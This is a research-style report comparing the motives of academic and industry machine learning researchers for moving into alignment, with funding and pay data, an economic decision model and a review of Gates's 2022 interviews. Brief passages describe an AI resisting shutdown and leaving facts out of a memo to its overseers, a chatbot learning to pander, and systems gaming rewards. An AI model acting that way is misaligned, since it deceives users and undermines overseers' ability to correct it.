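# How academic and industry machine learning researchers differ in their motives for moving into alignment

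## The two groups and what counts as a move into alignment

Alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend. Many alignment researchers started in other branches of machine learning, either as professors and doctoral students or as researchers at companies. Whether these two groups move for different reasons matters in practice because universities, companies and grant-makers can change pay, computing power and freedom to publish, but have much less influence over what a researcher cares about.

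For years alignment had little standing at universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago, and to a few established academics such as Stuart Russell, who opened a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the outlet that until quite recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe". Students now seek it out, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

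### Alignment research and AI safety research

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to give useful answers and trains it using user approval as a stand-in for usefulness. People often approve of hearing their own opinions, so the chatbot may learn to pander to them. Alignment researchers measure how often a model panders, look for the cause in the training signal, and try to change the signal so that the model stops pandering.

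*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, defines alignment in its glossary in terms of behaviour, goals and values. It adds that, in practice, most current work deals only with behaviour, because scientists still do not know what coherent goals or values today's models have, if any.

AI safety research is broader than alignment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This includes alignment, robustness against hostile inputs, tests for dangerous capabilities and the prevention of misuse. A model that writes malware for a criminal, for example, causes harm even though it does what its user wants. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes further, arguing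 that even successfully aligned systems do not necessarily make a society safe.

Researchers disagree about what the field includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include work on bias and privacy, which many people in the field treat as marginal. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists alignment alongside the related areas of control (constraining what a harmful model can do) and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Many surveys and job counts combine all of these, so a figure for "safety researchers" usually overstates the number working on alignment. A move into alignment requires a change of research problem, so a professor who adds the word "alignment" to the title of an old robustness project has not made one.

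That change can be hard. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to give evidence of what it will not do, even under pressure. On this view, the 0.1% of test cases that a system fails are more informative than its score of 99.9%. A researcher who built a career on raising average scores brings useful skills to alignment but loses some of the standing that came with them.

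### How the two groups work

Here, an academic researcher is a professor, postdoc or doctoral student whose main affiliation is with a university. The university generally pays a professor's salary, but much of the money for students and equipment comes from grants, which agencies, foundations or companies award for proposed research. After a trial period of several years, a professor can earn tenure, a permanent post that gives some protection to those who then choose unpopular problems.

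Professors formally choose their own topics, but they have to raise the money to study them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the federal National Science Foundation in the United States funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26%. Publications count towards promotion, and in Allen and Taufer's experience winning grants does too. They suspect that professors therefore pursue "what is fundable rather than what they consider most important", though they present this as a concern that surveys should test. For alignment, the source of the money also matters. The publication Transformer reports that federal agencies have little interest in the subject, and that most organisations in and around AI safety turn to private donors, often with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the gravest risks.

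Doctoral students live on stipends that average about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, by Transformer's estimate. An adviser's grant often pays the stipend, which limits the student to problems the adviser can supervise and fund. Unlike professors, who need promotion, students need papers and a thesis. They also have fewer years invested in an earlier specialism, so they tend to lose less pay, standing, skill or time by changing field or employer.

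Computing power is scarce for most academics. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academics, about 60% of them doctoral students, what computing power they could use for an experiment. They typically reported four GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. The sample is small, and it is partly self-selected because the team recruited by word of mouth and social media. Universities also differ widely in how many GPUs they have. The University of Texas at Austin passed 5,000 in late 2025, according to UT News' *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025).

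The typical published project may use similar computing power in academia and industry, although the largest projects happen at companies. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper and no strong relation between the number of GPUs and the senior author's sector. Only about one paper in six disclosed a number, however, and companies dominated the top of the range when the team measured processing speed instead of counting chips. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) also reports higher median capacity in language-processing papers with industry authors. The difference in purchases can be very large. In the same week in 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000, according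 to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*.

Access to models matters at least as much for alignment. Academics can download open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and study or retrain them freely. These models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, according to the Singapore document. Academics can also pay to send questions to a closed model, but they can't see inside it. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop, notes that joint projects and student internships let some of them use the internal clusters of companies such as Google and Meta. Company staff may work directly on a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, but some employees told Transformer that they have little more access than academics do.

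An industry researcher is a researcher employed by a company, whether or not it builds frontier models. Pay often includes equity, meaning shares in the company, which the employee comes to own over time on a vesting schedule. The standard schedule runs for four years and gives nothing to anyone who leaves in the first, according to Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. OpenAI shortened that wait to six months in April 2025 and dropped it in December (HR Grapevine, 2025). The sums are large, but the average in Fore's (2026) *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* covers some 4,000 employees, so it is a poor guide to what a particular researcher receives. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, as OpenAI did in the buyback of about $7 billion described in Mint's *OpenAI lets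 employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*.

Managers at a company typically decide which teams exist and how much computing power each one gets, and promotion depends on what they value. Researchers may also need clearance to publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that review by policy, communications and legal staff affected which projects people were willing to start. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered more room for research without a commercial use and doubted that such research would be as easy to do now. Conditions inside a company can change considerably while a researcher works there.

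### Five kinds of move

The phrase "moving into alignment" covers changes of very different size:

- An academic adds an alignment project. The professor keeps the post, the students and the old field, and can stop after one paper.
- A doctoral student picks alignment as a thesis topic. This commits several years, but at a point when the student has little to abandon.
- An academic takes leave at a company or joins one. Pay usually rises and access to models may improve, at the price of some control over topics and publication.
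- A company researcher transfers to an alignment team under the same employer. Salary and shares can carry on as before, and outsiders may never hear of it.
- A company researcher changes employer or joins a non-profit. Unvested shares are normally lost. Hilton took this route from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that he now runs.

The two groups overlap. David Duvenaud has been a professor at the University of Toronto since 2016 and also led a team at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024. Doctoral students spend summers at companies, and companies fund professors. Of the papers for which Hao and colleagues could identify a type of funder, 29% acknowledged corporate money. A sensible rule is to classify people by their main employer just before the move. Under this rule, someone who leaves a company for a non-profit counts as an industry researcher, although the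 non-profit belongs to neither sector.

Some moves are better evidence of a motive than others. A professor who joins a company that trains frontier models may gain pay, computing power and a new problem to work on, so ambition, curiosity and fear of dangerous AI would explain the decision equally well. A move that means giving up pay, access or standing rules out more explanations. An engineer who gives up unvested shares for a lower salary at a non-profit is probably not doing it for the money, but could be leaving because of a quarrel with a manager.

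### Motives, constraints and triggers

A motive is what a researcher hopes to gain or achieve by moving. A constraint, such as a grant tied to another topic or unvested shares, limits which moves the researcher can make. A trigger is the event that prompts the researcher to act. The three are easy to confuse because people often begin with the trigger when they explain a career change.

Anthropic's stock-market listing shows how the trigger for a move can differ from its motive. When trading began in November 2026, about 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. Palazzolo raised the possibility of departures the same day in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* An employee might have wanted for three years to do alignment research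 at a non-profit, and resign once the shares can be sold. The listing would trigger the move by loosening a financial constraint, but the motive would be three years old. An observer who saw only the date of the resignation might conclude that money had inspired it.

Other triggers change a researcher's beliefs rather than their constraints, such as when a new model does something its builders thought was a decade away. Company staff may see a model months before professors do, so the same event can influence the two sectors at different times.

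Three explanations could account for any difference between the groups:

- Different motives: academic and industry researchers want different things from alignment. Professors might be drawn by an open intellectual problem, for instance, and company staff by worry about the systems they help to build. If so, the difference should survive even where both have the same money, models and freedom.
- Different constraints: both groups want much the same things but face different obstacles. Differences should then shrink when the obstacles do, and moves should bunch around new grants, vesting dates or offers of computing power.
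- Beliefs and subfield: sector matters little once one knows how soon a researcher expects very powerful AI, how dangerous they think it will be, and what they worked on before. A professor and a company researcher who both study language models and both expect trouble soon should resemble each other more than they resemble the colleagues down the corridor.

These explanations can all be partly true. Someone who cares about income may have chosen a company over a university ten years earlier, in which case a difference in motives produced today's difference in constraints. Sector may also affect beliefs, because daily contact with an unreleased model might change a person's forecast. The economic model of job choice makes each explanation more precise, but separating them requires data that are hard to collect, ideally on the motives, beliefs and options of people in both sectors before any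 of them moved.

### Why stated reasons and samples of movers can mislead

Most of the evidence on motives is what researchers say about themselves, usually afterwards. People tend to remember their careers as more planned than they were. Concern for humanity also sounds better in public than a rejected grant or a bigger salary, and an employee may not be free to criticise a former employer. Transformer's source on publication review at OpenAI spoke only anonymously, for fear of professional retaliation. The same article includes two quite different accounts of why people do this work. According to a paper critical of research into scheming by AI systems, most safety researchers are genuinely concerned about powerful AI. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, writing about academics who took up one branch of interpretability, said that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There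 is free pizza." Neither account is based on a count of researchers' motives.

Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with what their first authors said about the GPUs they had used, and the two figures matched for only 39%. Almost half of the authors reported more than was listed in their paper. Some had run experiments that were left out of the final version, so bad memory doesn't explain every mismatch. This suggests that people asked about their past work may answer a somewhat different question from the one the researcher meant, and "why did you move?" can be interpreted in far more ways than "how many GPUs?"

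People who moved are also a selected sample. In an invented example, 100 professors and 100 company researchers are interested in alignment, and each group has 50 people who are mainly worried about harm and 50 who are mainly curious. Adding a project is easy for a professor, so 40 of the worried professors and 40 of the curious ones do it. Leaving a company for a non-profit is much harder, so 20 of the worried researchers do it but only 5 of the curious ones. In interviews with the movers, 50% of the professors and 80% of the company researchers would give worry as their main motive, even though the two groups started with the same mix of motives and differed only in how hard it was to move.

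Samples of people who stayed have the opposite fault, because they leave out those who moved. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers some years ago and found that most academics did not name computing resources as a major factor that could make them leave for industry. But academics who had already left for that reason were no longer counted as academics. The survey also found few differences between academia and industry in how much hardware people used or how worried they were about it, though heavy users were more worried. That pattern fits the beliefs-and-subfield explanation better than the other two, but the questions were about computing power, and the main findings do not single out alignment researchers.

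## What theory predicts about why each group would move

Economists who study scientists' careers ask how much pay or effort a scientist would give up to do one kind of work rather than another. Their main studies cover biologists, medical researchers and doctoral students across the sciences, and none deals with alignment. The studies are still relevant to the difference between professors and company researchers, because they estimate roughly how much freedom to publish and a change of topic matter to scientists.

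### Pay, publishing and the choice of sector

A scientist who enjoys open research should accept lower pay for a job that allows it. This is often hard to see in salary data, because employers offer the best scientists both more money and more freedom. Suppose a strong scientist has two offers, $130,000 without the right to publish and $120,000 with it, while a weaker colleague has one offer of $90,000 without it. Across the three offers, the right to publish seems to go with higher pay on average, even though the stronger scientist would give up $10,000 to publish.

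The economist Scott Stern, in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers before accepting one, and compared the offers made to each person to remove differences in ability. The offers that left more room for science paid less. This held among non-academic offers alone, so it isn't just the pay gap between universities and companies. The result depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person.

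*How much does it cost to be a scientist?* also finds that the wage gap between academia and industry falls from 28% to 13% after adjusting for personal differences and for scientists' own choice of sector. Academics could expect higher wages in industry if they spent more time on development, and lower wages if they spent more on research. If machine learning is similar, a professor who builds language models gives up more pay by staying at a university than one who proves theorems.

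Averages hide how much scientists differ in what they want. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering to weigh jobs that allowed publishing against better-paid jobs that did not. Some would refuse to give up publishing for almost any salary. Yet among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, over a third would give it up for no extra pay. People who valued recognition or wanted to contribute to society required more extra pay to give up publishing, while those who cared more about money required less.

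Some of this variety is between the two sectors. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), an earlier survey of over 400 doctoral students, measured their "taste for science", meaning their desire for independence, publishing, peer recognition and basic research. Students who preferred a career in industry had less of this taste than those who preferred academia, cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work close to a finished product. These were stated preferences, and some students will have ended up in the sector they didn't prefer.

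The two groups may therefore differ in motives before either has thought about dangerous AI. When a professor and a company researcher both start to worry about it, the professor has often already accepted a lower salary for more freedom. A second-year student is at an earlier stage. Inside Higher Ed reports that a later survey asked doctoral students the same questions twice, and that early in the degree the vast majority strongly preferred doing research and choosing their own projects.

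Start-ups and established firms also attract different people. In *Fire in the Belly?*, Sauermann (2017) used data on more than 10,000 US research and development employees and found that those at start-ups cared less about salary and job security, and more about independence and responsibility, than those at established firms. Roach and Sauermann followed over 2,300 doctoral students into their first jobs, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. High-ability graduates at start-ups earned roughly 20% less than their peers at established firms, according to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as start-ups, so their first employees may have had quite different motives from people who joined once the companies were rich and famous.

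### The cost of a new topic

Even a professor who moves into alignment without leaving their university has to take up a new research problem. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to make such a change, using applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The agency sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how close each scientist's past papers were to the topic and compared this with who applied. If scientists rarely apply for grants that would take them far from their past work, they must be reluctant to switch, and the size of the grants they pass up shows roughly how much money it would take to persuade them.

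*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change 30% of their research, which is more than any of the agency's common grants. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. A change of that size is small in practice. In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Plausible next projects within one standard deviation of the average include testing a dengue vaccine in the same species and finding a new way to track genetic changes in viruses.

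Scientists' decisions to apply depended far more on how close the advertised topic was to their past work than on money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers attributes the difficulty of changing topics partly to equipment, which routinely costs over $100,000 apiece, and partly to specialised knowledge and what scientists like doing.

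Myers compared grant applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. The winners published more, and on subjects closer to the advertised topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. If alignment grants work the same way, some professors who take them will return to their earlier research.

These dollar figures do not apply directly to machine learning. The $4 million would go to a laboratory, not to the scientist personally, and a machine learning group can use the same chips and software for many topics. The agency's staff also told Myers that they used targeted grants to fill gaps where few scientists were working. If scientists avoided those topics because they disliked them, the estimates are too high for a move to a topic that has become popular, such as alignment.

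Stern's biologists are also a poor guide to how much pay machine learning researchers would give up for freedom, since the biologists were not choosing between a stipend and shares in a frontier developer. None of these studies set out to measure a wish to prevent a catastrophe. The general pattern probably does carry over: people differ widely in how much pay they would give up for freedom, tend to choose a sector that suits them, and find short moves between topics much easier than long ones.

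### A model of the decision

A simple model brings these costs together with the wish to do good. A researcher compares a move into alignment with staying put over the next four years. The change in pay is in dollars. The researcher scores the changes in freedom to publish, in access to models and computing power, and in expected good done in points, and uses three weights, *f*, *a* and *g*, to convert the points into dollars. If *g* is $50,000, for example, the researcher would give up $50,000 over the four years to do one more point of good. The researcher moves if:

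pay + (*f* × freedom) + (*a* × access) + (*g* × good) > switching cost

Rearranging this gives the weight on doing good that tips the decision:

tipping weight = (switching cost − pay − *f* × freedom − *a* × access) ÷ good

Expected good rises with how dangerous the researcher thinks AI is and how much difference they think their own work can make. *g* and expected good affect the decision only through their product, so a mildly altruistic researcher who thinks catastrophe is likely may act exactly like a very altruistic one who thinks it is unlikely, and an observer can't tell them apart from their moves alone.

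All the numbers below are invented. The three researchers have identical tastes, with *f* and *a* both at $20,000 a point, and each expects 5 points of good from the move, so the example shows the effect of constraints alone. The amounts are in thousands of dollars over four years.

| Researcher and move | Pay | Freedom | Access | Switching cost | Tipping weight per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
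| Tenured professor redirects the lab | 0 | 0 | −40 | 400 | 88 |
| Second-year student picks an alignment thesis | 0 | 0 | −40 | 40 | 16 |
| Company researcher leaves for a non-profit | −400 | +80 | −80 | 650 | 210 |

The professor keeps the same post and salary. The $400,000 switching cost covers an old grant that the professor can no longer renew, a few years of slower publishing, and the retraining of students. Access falls by 2 points because the lab's chips suit its old problems better than large language models. To justify the move, doing good has to be worth $440,000 in total, or $88,000 a point. The student has the same access problem but would lose little besides a half-written paper, so $16,000 a point is enough.

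The company researcher gives up $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in unvested shares, and faces $50,000 in other switching costs. The gain from more freedom to publish happens to offset the loss from worse access to models. The researcher's tipping weight is about thirteen times the student's, although both have the same preferences and beliefs.

#### A computing grant

A grant that added 5 points of access, worth $100,000 to each academic, would lower the student's tipping weight to −$4,000, so even a student with no interest in doing good would take up alignment for the computing power. The professor's would fall only to $68,000, because most of the professor's cost of moving is unrelated to computing power. If the grant also paid to retrain the lab, cutting the switching cost to $250,000, the professor's tipping weight would drop to $38,000. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists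 change the focus of their laboratory. The company researcher would benefit only if the non-profit got the computing power, and even then would have a tipping weight of $190,000 a point.

#### An internal vacancy

A vacancy on the company's own alignment team that is open only to employees makes no difference to the professor or the student, but it greatly changes the company researcher's choice. If a transfer leaves pay, shares, freedom and access unchanged, the researcher might lose only standing, worth $60,000, and expect to do 3 points of good instead of 5 because managers choose the problems. The tipping weight for moving into alignment would then fall from $210,000 to $20,000 per point.

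The vacancy also makes the researcher less likely to leave. The non-profit now has to be better than the transfer as well as the old job. Compared with the transfer, it offers 2 more points of good at an extra cost of $990,000, so only someone with a weight above $495,000 a point would choose it. A researcher who thinks the company's alignment team does no good would ignore the vacancy, and would still leave at any weight above $210,000 a point.

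#### A vesting date

Vesting dates don't affect the academics. If a quarter of the company researcher's shares vests each year, the tipping weight for leaving falls by $30,000 a year until all the shares have vested. It is then $90,000, almost the same as the professor's. New grants of shares, which companies use to keep staff, would raise it again.

Vesting can also delay someone who has already decided to leave. At a weight of $250,000 a point, the company researcher prefers the non-profit job to their current one by about $18,000 a month, excluding the shares. If $150,000 of shares vests in two months, waiting costs about $35,000 and is clearly worth it.

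### When and where each group should move

In the model, the same event can produce very different responses in the two sectors. Suppose that the weights in every group are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000 a point, and that a new AI system convinces everyone that alignment work does twice as much good as they had thought. All the tipping weights halve. The share of professors willing to redirect their labs rises from 12% to 56%, while the share of students willing to choose an alignment thesis rises only from 84% to 92%. No company researcher leaves for a non-profit, because the new tipping weight for that move, $105,000, is still above the highest weight anyone has. Everyone has changed their minds by the same amount, but an observer might conclude that the event had frightened professors and not company staff.

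Theory predicts that students will move early, before they settle on a thesis topic, and often without outside help. It predicts that professors will move when an old commitment ends. If a professor's existing grant runs out and the switching cost falls to $250,000, the tipping weight drops from $88,000 to $58,000 without any new computing power. Theory also predicts that professors will move in steps, starting with a side project, because short moves are much cheaper than long ones.

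Professors often change topics less deliberately than the model assumes. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers, almost all of whom stressed the role of chance. Failed experiments led some to new questions, and collaborators often had a strong influence. Many of those who changed direction could do so because their funding gave them some protected space. One interviewee compared funders to trains, which can only reach a fixed destination, and jeeps, which can explore. If machine learning professors are similar, flexible funding and a colleague who already works on alignment may matter as much as a grant specifically for alignment.

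Theory predicts that company researchers will transfer to alignment teams when vacancies open and leave their companies after vesting dates or share sales. It also predicts more departures when a company closes an alignment team or when its staff lose faith in the team's work.

The same trade-offs predict which problems each group would choose. Professors would choose problems close to their old specialism that they can study on open-weight models with modest computing power. Someone who spent ten years on robustness might test whether a model still behaves well when given hostile inputs. Researchers who transfer inside a company would take up problems that need its unreleased models and that managers consider useful. Those who leave for a non-profit lose access to those models, so they would favour work that the company would not have funded or let them publish.

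Different tastes would add to these effects. If company researchers care more about money, as Roach and Sauermann's data on students suggest, they would give up less money to do the same amount of good, and even fewer of them would leave. Those who did leave would differ more from their colleagues than the professors who redirected their labs would differ from theirs. Grants and vesting dates should affect when people move whether or not tastes differ, so timing alone cannot show whether the two groups have different motives.

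### Whether incentives favour capabilities work

Capabilities work aims to make AI systems more powerful. According to a common argument, self-interest pushes researchers towards it even if they would like someone to solve alignment. Companies can sell a more capable model, so they pay well for the work. Researchers also get recognition for it more easily, because anyone can see a higher test score, while nobody can yet be sure that an alignment method will work in a much more powerful system. And if alignment succeeds, everyone benefits, whether or not they worked on it.

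Suppose a researcher values their own survival at $10 million and sees a 1% chance that their work will lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. In purely selfish terms, the work is worth $5,000 to them. If they also care about 200 friends and relatives, each a tenth as much as themselves, it is worth $105,000. That is enough for the student, who needs $80,000 in total, and for the company researcher who could transfer, who needs $60,000. It is much too little for the professor or for a company researcher who would have to leave.

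The company researcher then gets a second offer, from a capabilities team. It has the same switching cost as the transfer but pays $200,000 more over the four years and comes with computing power worth another $40,000. If capabilities work does neither good nor harm, the researcher will choose alignment only at a weight above $80,000 a point, up from $20,000 before the second offer, so the person who cares about 200 friends and relatives takes the capabilities job.

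The result depends heavily on what a researcher believes about capabilities work. A researcher who thinks it does 2 points of harm would choose alignment if they valued each point of good at $48,000 or more. If they thought it did 2 points of good, by speeding up medicine or keeping a careful company in the lead, that threshold would rise to $240,000. Two colleagues with the same salary and the same concern for humanity could therefore easily end up on different teams because they disagree about the effects of capabilities work.

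There are two good objections to the argument. First, some alignment methods make a model more useful to customers, so companies have a commercial reason to fund them, and the pay gap may be small for that kind of work. Second, alignment can grow without attracting the average researcher, as long as a minority care enough. Sauermann and Roach's results show that scientists with similar training can differ widely in what they would give up to publish.

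The argument is strongest for company researchers, who may have to choose between two teams with different pay and prospects. It is weaker for students, whose stipends are usually the same whatever their thesis topic, and for tenured professors, whose salaries do not depend on their topic, though it can still affect their grants and publications. On this reasoning, raising pay for alignment staff at companies would remove an obstacle that most academics do not face in their own salaries.

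### What a move reveals about its motive

Suppose a frontier developer offers the tenured professor a job on its alignment team. Over four years the job pays $1.2 million more and brings 5 points of access, worth $100,000. The professor loses 4 points of freedom to publish, worth $80,000, and bears a switching cost of $600,000, which includes giving up tenure. The professor is $620,000 better off before counting any good done, and so would accept whatever weight they place on doing good, even zero.

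Interviewing the professor may not help much, because the job does pay more and give access to better models, and the professor may well believe that it does good. To identify the motive, we need to know which of these the professor could have done without. If the offer came with no rise in pay, the professor would accept only with a weight on doing good of at least $116,000 a point, but the company never made that offer, so nobody can observe the answer.

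Offers that people turned down would be better evidence, which is why Stern compared several offers to each biologist. If the professor also had an offer from the developer's capabilities team at $200,000 more, with the same freedom and computing power, then choosing the alignment team would show that something about the work was worth at least $200,000 to the professor, though that something might still be curiosity. However, few researchers publish the offers they have refused.

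In the model, if someone gives up money to move, we can infer a minimum weight that they give to doing good. A company researcher who leaves for the non-profit before any shares have vested must value doing good at $210,000 a point or more. Leaving a month before $150,000 of shares vests would be far stronger evidence that the researcher cares about doing good. Waiting that month would delay only a forty-eighth of the good, so the weight would have to be above $1.5 million a point.

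A figure that high is also reason for suspicion, because the model leaves out quarrels with managers. People may give up money to win the respect of friends who admire sacrifice, or because they think the shares are overpriced. The same sum matters less to some people than to others. An early employee with $20 million can give up another $600,000 without much hardship, and a researcher who expects AI to upend the economy within five years may see little point in saving for retirement.

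Researchers who stay are not necessarily indifferent to doing good either. In the example, a company researcher with a weight of $200,000 a point and no internal vacancy stays, while a professor with a weight of $90,000 a point redirects the lab, even though the company researcher cares more than twice as much about doing good.

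## What researchers in each sector say in interviews and surveys

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held 97 interviews with AI researchers in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. They are the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two sectors. Gates presented each researcher with the case for worrying about advanced AI and asked many whether they would work on alignment. Only three said they already did, so the interviews are mostly evidence of how willing people were to move, not why anyone had moved.

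### The Gates interviews

Gates writes in *Interviews* that 92 of the 97 interviewees were selected at random from submissions in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and that the other five came from outside recommendations. The sample was still self-selected, since Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people contacted agreed to talk. The invitation email described a study of how active researchers see AI and did not mention AI safety, so it should not have attracted mainly people who were already worried. Gates paid the interviewees, and thought the sample leaned towards friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to help or to earn the money. A fee probably matters less to a well-paid company researcher than to a student, so the volunteers from the two sectors may have differed in ways unrelated to AI.

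Of the 97 respondents, 66 worked only in academia, 21 only in industry, 7 in both and 3 at research institutes. The academics were mostly junior, with 38 doctoral students and 8 postdocs but only 15 professors in the sample. At least half of the 28 people with company jobs worked for firms with more than 50,000 employees, so their answers are a poor guide to what staff thought at OpenAI or Anthropic, which were small companies then.

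Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked what people hoped and feared from AI, and whether they expected systems that could do every current job, such as an "AI CEO". Gates then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. For example, an AI CEO might be told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, but nobody knows how to express that condition mathematically. The second was that such a system would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, because it could not reach its goal once off. If it needed human approval for a plan, it might leave unfavourable facts out of its memo.

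In the early interviews, Gates asked how people had come to work on their topic and what motivated them, which was the question closest to this report's subject. Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud*, from 2 February 2022, opens with it. Gates later dropped the question from the standard list, and only 22 of the 97 people interviewed answered it. If company researchers gave their usual share of those answers, about six came from industry. The question was also about the work people were already doing, which for nearly all of them was not alignment.

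To count the answers, one assistant labelled most of the transcripts, with help and occasional corrections from Gates. The assistant could see who was speaking, and nobody checked all the labels a second time. Anyone who accepted an argument at any point in the conversation counted as accepting it, including at least 18 people who both accepted and rejected the first argument within an hour.

### Sympathy for the risk arguments

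Academic and industry researchers held similar beliefs. Of the 68 academics who answered on both arguments, 44% accepted both. The share in industry was slightly lower, but the margins of error overlapped heavily. In both sectors, then, many people who accepted one argument did not accept the other.

Gates also found little difference over timing, with only a weak tendency, based on very small numbers, for company researchers to expect powerful AI sooner than professors did. About three quarters of all the interviewees said that AI able to replace all current jobs would arrive one day. Of these, 32% mentioned a date within 50 years, 40% a date between 50 and 200 years away, and 18% a later one, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some people gave more than one answer.)

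Researchers' subfield seemed to matter more. The table shows how many people in each of six subfields never accepted each argument. The subfields are based on the interests listed on their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and some people appear in more than one row.

| Subfield | People | Never accepted that AI will miss its designers' intentions | Never accepted that AI will resist being switched off |
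|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 11 | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Safety, fairness, privacy and related areas | 17 | 18% | 29% |

Researchers in computer vision and those in safety-related work differ by 39 percentage points on the first argument, far more than academia and industry differ on any argument, which fits the idea that beliefs and subfield matter more than sector. Reinforcement learning researchers may have found the first argument plausible because they train systems with rewards and regularly see them collect the reward in unwanted ways.

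The subfield figures are weak evidence, however, because they depend heavily on how researchers are labelled. When Gates's team grouped people by how they described their own work in the interview, the share of deep learning researchers who never accepted the first argument rose from 35% to 55%.

Within academia, researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of about 0.37 across 67 people. The team compared many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some correlations of this size could have appeared by chance. If this one is real, two professors at different universities may disagree about the risk more than the average professor and the average company researcher do.

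#### What accepting an argument meant

Researchers can accept that AI might go wrong without being worried about it. Gates lists the most common objections to the first argument. Some people thought researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, or that testing would catch it before anyone released a dangerous system. Others thought alignment did not have to be perfect, or pointed out that humans are not aligned with one another either. Seventeen people said they were more concerned about misuse, and 11 said AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

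These beliefs affect how much good a researcher expects to do by moving into alignment. Someone who cares a great deal about humanity but expects ordinary engineering to solve alignment has little reason to give up a career to work on it.

Eighty-three of the interviewees let Gates share anonymised transcripts, which show how these beliefs can fit together in one person. In *Interview with cvgig* (Gates, 2022), a computational neuroscientist said "I completely agree" to the first argument, and doubted that a society or even a company could ever settle on a clear objective for such a system. But the neuroscientist also thought general AI was more than 50 years away, and considered climate change, pandemics and nuclear war more likely causes of social collapse. Asked about the risks of AI, the neuroscientist named government surveillance and military targeting.

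The neuroscientist was bothered most that so few people in the field tried to understand how neural networks work. Companies could make large sums from small improvements in performance, and most conference papers just showed that one method beat another. The neuroscientist blamed "the funding structure, and the incentive structure for the scientists" and thought progress would stall without better understanding. The neuroscientist also objected on ethical grounds to building systems that nobody understands.

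A person with these views might take up interpretability without expecting a catastrophe in their lifetime. Outsiders would probably count this as a move into alignment and might assume that fear was the motive. Motives can also shape beliefs, as well as result from them. The neuroscientist admitted that a dislike of simply adding more computing power might have biased their forecast.

### Interest in working on alignment

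Gates got some kind of answer from 55 people about whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. The wording of the question varied a lot. One person might be asked what would motivate them to work on long-term risks, and another how they might have come to be working on them a year later. Some misunderstood and said they already worked on safety, by which they meant robustness or fairness in current systems.

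Gates asked the question more often in later interviews, and tended not to ask people who thought that advanced AI would never arrive or that the arguments were wrong, so as not to frustrate them. No answer is recorded for 68% of those who never accepted the first argument, compared with 33% of those who did. The people who answered were therefore more receptive than the sample as a whole. The 13 who were interested are 24% of those who answered but 13% of all 97. The lower figure would be the better estimate if nobody else had been interested.

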